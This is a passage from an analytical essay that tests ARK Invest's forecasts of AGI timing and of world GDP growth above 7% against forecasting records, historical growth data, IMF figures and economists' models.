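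There is quite a lot of evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions about current events, had given only a 9.3% chance to the result AI achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 7.2% to its result on MMLU. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

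Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts with results. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

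Other evidence suggests that the bias is limited to certain kinds of question. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions on Metaculus itself and found no overall bias. Users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Many of those questions closed before ChatGPT, so they may be weak evidence about the years since. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that 352 AI experts surveyed in 2016 had been remarkably accurate about what AI would be able to do by 2023. Their one clear miss was too optimistic, a 90% confidence that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. The next survey, in 2022, was less accurate. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. Todd found that most forecasters were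 right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that extending current trends beat most individual forecasters. Those trends were in measured quantities such as benchmark scores, whereas ARK extended a trend in people's opinions, so the finding does not directly support ARK's method. Benchmark scores can keep rising as developers add computing power and improve their methods, but a trend in opinions can end abruptly if forecasters notice they have been revising their forecasts too slowly and correct them all at once.

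The evidence of bias is also strongest for written tests, which models passed sooner than forecasters expected. Because models have largely passed the written tests in the Metaculus question, those parts now matter least. The remaining parts are mostly robotics and a long Turing test, for which there is no comparable record of forecasts being too late.

### The forecast since January 2024

The median has moved in both directions since ARK published the chart. The last two columns below show the wait under each projection. The second projection uses the 16-month halving time.

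| Date | Metaculus median | Wait in years | Well tuned | Error continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about 2032 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | about 7 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2026 | November 2030 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.1 |

In early 2025, ARK's second projection looked accurate. A year later the median forecast had moved back to 2033, and the expected wait for AGI was almost as long as when ARK drew the chart. The median has since moved earlier again, to 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Over the whole period, the expected date has moved a little more than a year earlier. Judged by the crowd's later forecasts, its earlier ones were still somewhat too late, but the projection that assumed well-tuned forecasts has been closer than the one that assumed the error would continue.

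The weaker question is a clearer example of overshooting. When The Decoder wrote about it, Metaculus users expected weak AGI in January 2026, but by summer 2026 they expected it in September 2027.

Other groups expect a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. Both groups put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. To meet the survey's definition, a system must outperform 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Robotics is not required. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians from the 2022 tournament of 2060 for superforecasters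 and 2046 for experts.

These later dates deserve some scepticism, given how badly superforecasters did on benchmarks. But the superforecasters' definition of AGI fits Winton's economic argument better than a test involving a model car. A chart based on their answers would still slope downwards and would put AGI well beyond the five-year horizon of most ARK forecasts.

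## The forecast that world growth will pass 7% a year

ARK's growth forecast doesn't include a date for AGI. Winton set out the forecast in February 2024 in an ARK Invest newsletter article, *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth, & More*. Using mostly historical evidence, he argued that world real GDP could grow by an average of 7% a year through 2030, faster than in any single year since 1950.

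### Ten times richer, sooner each time

Winton measures an era's growth by its "time to 10x", the number of years the economy would need to become ten times as large at that era's pace. For a yearly growth rate $g$,

$$T = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1+g)}$$

so growth of 7% gives 34 years. The last column below converts his figures back into growth rates.

| Era | Technologies Winton credits | Time to 10x (years) | Growth per year |
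|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1000 | Waterwheel, concrete | 16,500 | 0.014% |
| To 1500 | Heavy plough | 1,600 | 0.14% |
| First industrial revolution | Steam engine | 720 | 0.3% |
| Second industrial revolution | Railways, electricity, telephone, combustion engine | 150 | 1.5% |
| Since about 1950 | Chips, personal computers, internet | 65 | 3.6% |
| ARK's forecast to 2030 | Robots, AI and the other platforms | about 30 | about 8% |

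Winton says his forecast is nearly three times faster than the consensus, which puts the consensus at a little over 2.5% a year. He compares the consensus rate to "a rendition of the dark ages", although it would be higher than the rate in every era before 1950 in the table.

He plotted these figures against the logarithm of the number of years left until 2050, and they fell close to a straight line. Suppose $\tau$ years remain until 2050. If the vertical scale is logarithmic too, a straight line means

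$$T = a\,\tau^{k}, \qquad g \approx \frac{\ln 10}{a\,\tau^{k}}.$$

Growth rises without limit as $\tau$ shrinks to zero. Extending the line therefore assumes that growth becomes infinite in 2050, and a large acceleration in the 2020s follows from that assumption.

Winton chose 2050 because it fitted the data best, but he acknowledged that the scaling is "doing a lot of the work" and that slight tweaks could change the timing. They could change it a great deal. The simplest such line, with $k = 1$, drawn through the postwar figure of 65 years placed at 1985, gives growth of about 10% in 2027 if the end date is 2050. An end date of 2040 gives 16%, and 2100 gives less than 6%. The line has three adjustable numbers (its slope, its height and the end date), and Winton's text gives only five eras to fit them to.

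Other researchers have taken the same pattern seriously. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a statistical model to 12,000 years of world output for the funder Open Philanthropy, and its median date for infinite growth was 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy can be unstable, not as a literal forecast. The usual explanation for accelerating growth is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. By Angus Maddison's estimates, world growth averaged 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and about 3% over the next three decades, when it should have been speeding up according to the curve.

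Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that AI could restore the loop, because an economy can build more AI workers much faster than it can raise more people. He thought this made growth of 30% a year plausible this century. But his argument depends on AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, including research. If such AI is what would make growth accelerate again, Winton's historical case requires something close to AGI after all.

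### Wood's shorter version

Wood tells the story in fewer steps in her overview of this year's ARK Invest report. She says growth averaged 0.6% a year for the 400 years to 1900 and 3% for the 125 years since. She credits railways, telephones, electricity and the combustion engine with this fivefold rise, so a further rise of two and a half times seems conservative to her.

The 400-year average obscures a rise in growth. On Maddison's figures, which ARK lists among its sources, growth was about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.9% from 1820 to 1870 and 1.9% from 1870 to 1900. It then stayed near 2% until 1950, through two world wars and the Depression. Growth exceeded 3% only after 1950, some seventy years after Edison's first power station. Winton's 2024 table includes a middle era of 1.5% growth, which the newer version leaves out.

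The historical record supports the idea that new technology can permanently raise growth, but it offers little support for a jump from 3% to 7% within five years, since the last increase of that size took most of a century.

The 2026 chart also has a new horizontal axis. Winton (2026) plots growth since 100,000 BC against the logarithm of years until 2030 in *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, the slides for his talk on this year's report. If the axis stops one year short of 2030, the five forecast years take up about half the width of the previous 125. On this chart, ARK's growth forecast is 7.3%, compared with 3.1% from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

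### More investment and better returns

No one can tell from history which activities will produce the extra growth. In his talk for Interactive Brokers, Winton lists four ways new technology raises growth: it attracts investment, earns a better return on that investment, turns unpaid activity into paid activity, and frees people's time.

His slides show the investment alone adding 1.9 percentage points to yearly growth. Wood expects technology investment to reach 12% of GDP, from a level she compares with the 3 or 4% of the early car industry. A rise of about 8 points over five years would add roughly 1.6 points a year, so the two figures are at least consistent. But the boost lasts only while investment is rising as a share of GDP, so it would end once that share levels off at 12%.

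The calculation also assumes that the money and workers would otherwise have been idle. Winton says that large technology companies had been "sitting on cash". But a company's cash is usually on loan to someone else, and the builders and electricians who put up a data centre would mostly have been working on other projects.

There is already some evidence of this. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data centres have raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. These are total increases since mid-2024, so the effect on yearly growth is smaller. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on other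 non-residential construction, excluding power, fell 13% in a year after adjusting for costs.

Furman's figure understates the effect on world output, because he assumes that the US imports 75% of what the extra investment buys, and those imports are other countries' output. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, grew 8.7% in 2025. But Taiwan is a small part of the world economy, and Furman's model shows how far higher interest rates can offset a boom when the economy is near full employment.

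He also leaves out any gain in productivity, which is Winton's second channel. So far that gain seems small. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes older than generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Returns might still improve as use spreads, but according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), productivity may need to nearly triple to justify the technology companies' $1 trillion in spending.

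### A robot in the house

Winton explains the other two channels with a household robot. An average American homeowner pays $2,600 a year to cleaners, electricians and other helpers, which GDP counts. The household also does work that would cost $65,000 at average wages, which GDP doesn't count. With a humanoid robot, he says, about $60,000 a year would appear in GDP. His slide gives the parts:

| Item | Per year |
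|---|---|
| One year's share of the robot's purchase price | $20,000 |
| Running costs for work that replaces paid services | $3,600 |
| Paid work the owners do with half their freed time | $31,000 |
| Running costs for work nobody did before | $7,100 |
| Total | $61,700 |

In the talk, he calls this a "more than 30-fold increase in GDP", but dividing $60,000 by $2,600 gives 23, and the slide's total gives 24.

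Much of the $20,000 is housework that was already being done but wasn't counted in GDP until the household paid for a machine to do it. Arthur Pigou described the well-known reverse case, in which national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper. The robot itself is a new product, but the household has to give up something to buy it. Winton suggests it would give up a car, but he doesn't subtract the lost car sales.

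The price also looks too high. At $20,000 a year over a five-year life, the robot costs $100,000, which Winton thinks owners would be willing to pay. But ARK expects Wright's law to bring the price down to $20,000–25,000, as Krasnova reports for the investment site Oninvest. At $25,000, the robot would cost $5,000 a year instead of $20,000.

The $31,000 would be new output if people did the work. Earning it at about $36 an hour would take each household 16 or 17 more hours of paid work a week. Across the 90 million owner-occupied homes on Winton's slide, that would raise total hours worked in the US by more than a quarter. Many homeowners are retired, and employers would have to want all those extra hours at average wages, while ARK's most aggressive software scenario has AI automating 81% of knowledge work. In the same talk, Winton says robotaxi passengers could work in the time they save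 but will likely watch Netflix instead.

Winton may also count some of this money twice. Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up spending or by adding up incomes, and the two methods give the same total. Winton adds spending on robots to the wages homeowners earn in the time the robots free up. If some homeowners use that time to work in robot factories, their wages are already included in the price of the robots.

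He then claims that 80% adoption over five years would lift US growth from 2–3% to 5–6%. The arithmetic works, because a net gain of $59,100 for each of 72 million homes comes to about $4.3 trillion, or 14% of US GDP. Spread over five years, that adds about 2.6 points a year to growth. With a $25,000 robot and no extra paid work, the same calculation gives about 0.6 points a year. Either boost fades after five years as adoption levels off.

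Eighty per cent adoption would take more than 14 million robots a year on average, close to the number of new cars Americans buy annually. Manufacturers shipped fewer than 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, by most estimates. Winton places the investment in humanoids "into the 2030s", and on another slide, ARK projects that Tesla's Optimus will reach human-level performance around 2030. Household robots are therefore a poor reason to expect 7% growth before 2030. Even if they arrived on time, the US accounts for about 15% of world output at the purchasing-power weights behind the IMF's headline figure, so the full 2.6 points would add about 0.4 points to world growth.

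### Cheap taxis

Robotaxis could arrive sooner. Winton values the time Americans spend driving at more than $4 trillion a year in unpaid wages, and expects passengers to pay part of that amount for rides.

Peter Diamandis, writing up an interview with Wood in *Big Ideas 2026*, gives ARK's forecast that Tesla will charge 20 cents a mile at scale, against an Uber average of $2.80. If Americans paid 20 cents for each of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles they drive a year, the fares would total about $660 billion, or 2% of GDP. Households would also stop buying many of the cars, repairs and insurance policies they pay for now, so total spending could easily fall. Statisticians would count part of the drop in taxi fares as extra real output, which helps ARK's case, but how much depends on the weight they give a service that few people use today.

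ARK's claims about robotaxis are also in tension with each other. On Winton's slide, robotaxis speed up the replacement of vehicles and so increase investment. Wood, however, says that 24 million robotaxis could cover every urban mile in the country, to show how far the car market might shrink.

### Three years of ordinary growth

ARK Invest originally forecast growth of more than 7% "during the next 7 years", in *Big Ideas 2024*. That window runs from 2024 to 2030, and three of its years are nearly over. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world growth at 3.4% in 2024. For the later years, 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, gives the Fund's October figures of 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. The average is about 3.3%. To reach 7% over the whole window, growth from 2027 to 2030 would have to be

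$$\left(\frac{1.07^{7}}{1.034 \times 1.035 \times 1.031}\right)^{1/4} - 1 \approx 9.8\%$$

a year. The IMF expects 3.4% in 2027. The highest figure in its tables since 2018 is 6.7%, in 2021, when the world was recovering from a 2.7% fall.

ARK has since changed the period the forecast covers. In this year's talk, Winton forecasts average growth above 7% over "the latter half of this decade". If that means 2026 to 2030, growth has to average 8% from 2027 to meet the forecast. Wood says only that growth will accelerate towards 7% or more by 2030, and one strong year at the end could satisfy that. Each version is easier to meet than the last, but people quote all three as the same 7% forecast.

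Economists do have models in which growth of 10% or more is possible. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, get an explosion from a modified version of the Solow model, which undergraduates learn. In the ordinary model, adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains, so investment alone can't sustain growth. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears. In the simplest case output is a fixed multiple $A$ of the capital stock, and the economy grows at

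$$g = sA - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output invested and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With $s = 0.3$, $A = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, growth is 10% a year for as long as those numbers hold.

Moll and Imas don't expect growth that fast any time soon. It would require automation to be fast and reach the whole economy, including messy jobs and goods that depend on scarce materials or human contact. People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If those things become very cheap, they can shrink as a share of the economy, and growth then depends on the work that machines still can't do. They think 4 to 5% a year is a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

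That baseline is closer to ARK's forecast than it first appears. The IMF expects advanced economies to grow 2.1% this year, so Moll and Imas allow for an extra 2 or 3 points. If poorer countries gained as much, world growth would be 5 to 6%. Moll and Imas disagree with Winton mainly about speed, since they expect growth to rise gradually and his forecast requires the increase almost at once.

### From 7% to double digits

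The forecast has grown as people repeated it. Diamandis called it "The 7% Global GDP Growth Singularity", repeated Wood's history, including the fivefold step, and added Elon Musk's prediction of triple-digit growth within the decade. Krasnova wrote that robots in 80% of American homes would add $6 trillion to GDP. On Winton's slide, the $6 trillion is for robots in all 90 million owner-occupied homes, and the 80% is from the separate claim about growth rates.

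Wood has forecast the fastest growth. On 29 August 2026 Musk reposted Winton with the comment "The AI riptide is already underway". Wood replied that the number of tokens AI models process had risen 25-fold in a year and would probably push real GDP growth "toward double digit territory". This was lower than the 30 to 50% she had forecast in 2022. *Elon Musk Says, "The AI Riptide Is Already Underway"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) compared her post with ARK's outlook for 2026, which has nominal growth, which includes inflation, of 6 to 8%. For real growth to reach 10% in the same economy, prices would have to fall by 2 to 4% a year. US inflation was 3.7% at the time, and real growth in the second quarter was 1.5%.

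虎嗅网's *木头姐预言AI推理Token用量增长25倍或使美国GDP达两位数增长* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, answers the token argument. A count of tokens measures activity rather than value added, which is what GDP measures. Companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable around 2000, and much of it sat unused for years. Mobile data traffic later grew exponentially without a matching rise in GDP. The article also warns that AI could draw capital away from older businesses, which fits Furman's construction figures.

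### What GDP misses

In the 2024 newsletter, Winton also argued that AI software, blockchains and multiomics could transform the economy without the change showing up in macroeconomic statistics. He may well be right. If an AI model gives someone good medical advice for free, GDP barely moves. Moll and Imas also expect GDP to miss some of the benefits.

But statistics also missed a lot of growth in the past. The economist William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s that conventional price indexes had missed most of the fall in the cost of light since 1800, and so had understated growth during the revolutions in Winton's table. Correcting the forecast for hidden gains without also correcting the historical figures would exaggerate the acceleration. Winton's accounting is also uneven because he counts the full rise in GDP when a household starts paying for work it used to do itself, although that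 rise overstates the improvement.

The argument also makes the forecast harder to test. ARK forecast real GDP, which the IMF publishes. If the figure for 2030 turns out to be 3%, ARK could reply that true growth was 7% and the statisticians missed the rest, and nobody could show otherwise without first agreeing on another measure. Diamandis, who calls GDP "broken", proposes gross national income (GNI), which is GDP plus the income residents receive from abroad, minus the income paid to foreigners. GNI treats free software and better medicine exactly as GDP does, and the two measures are the same for the world as a whole because payments between countries cancel out.
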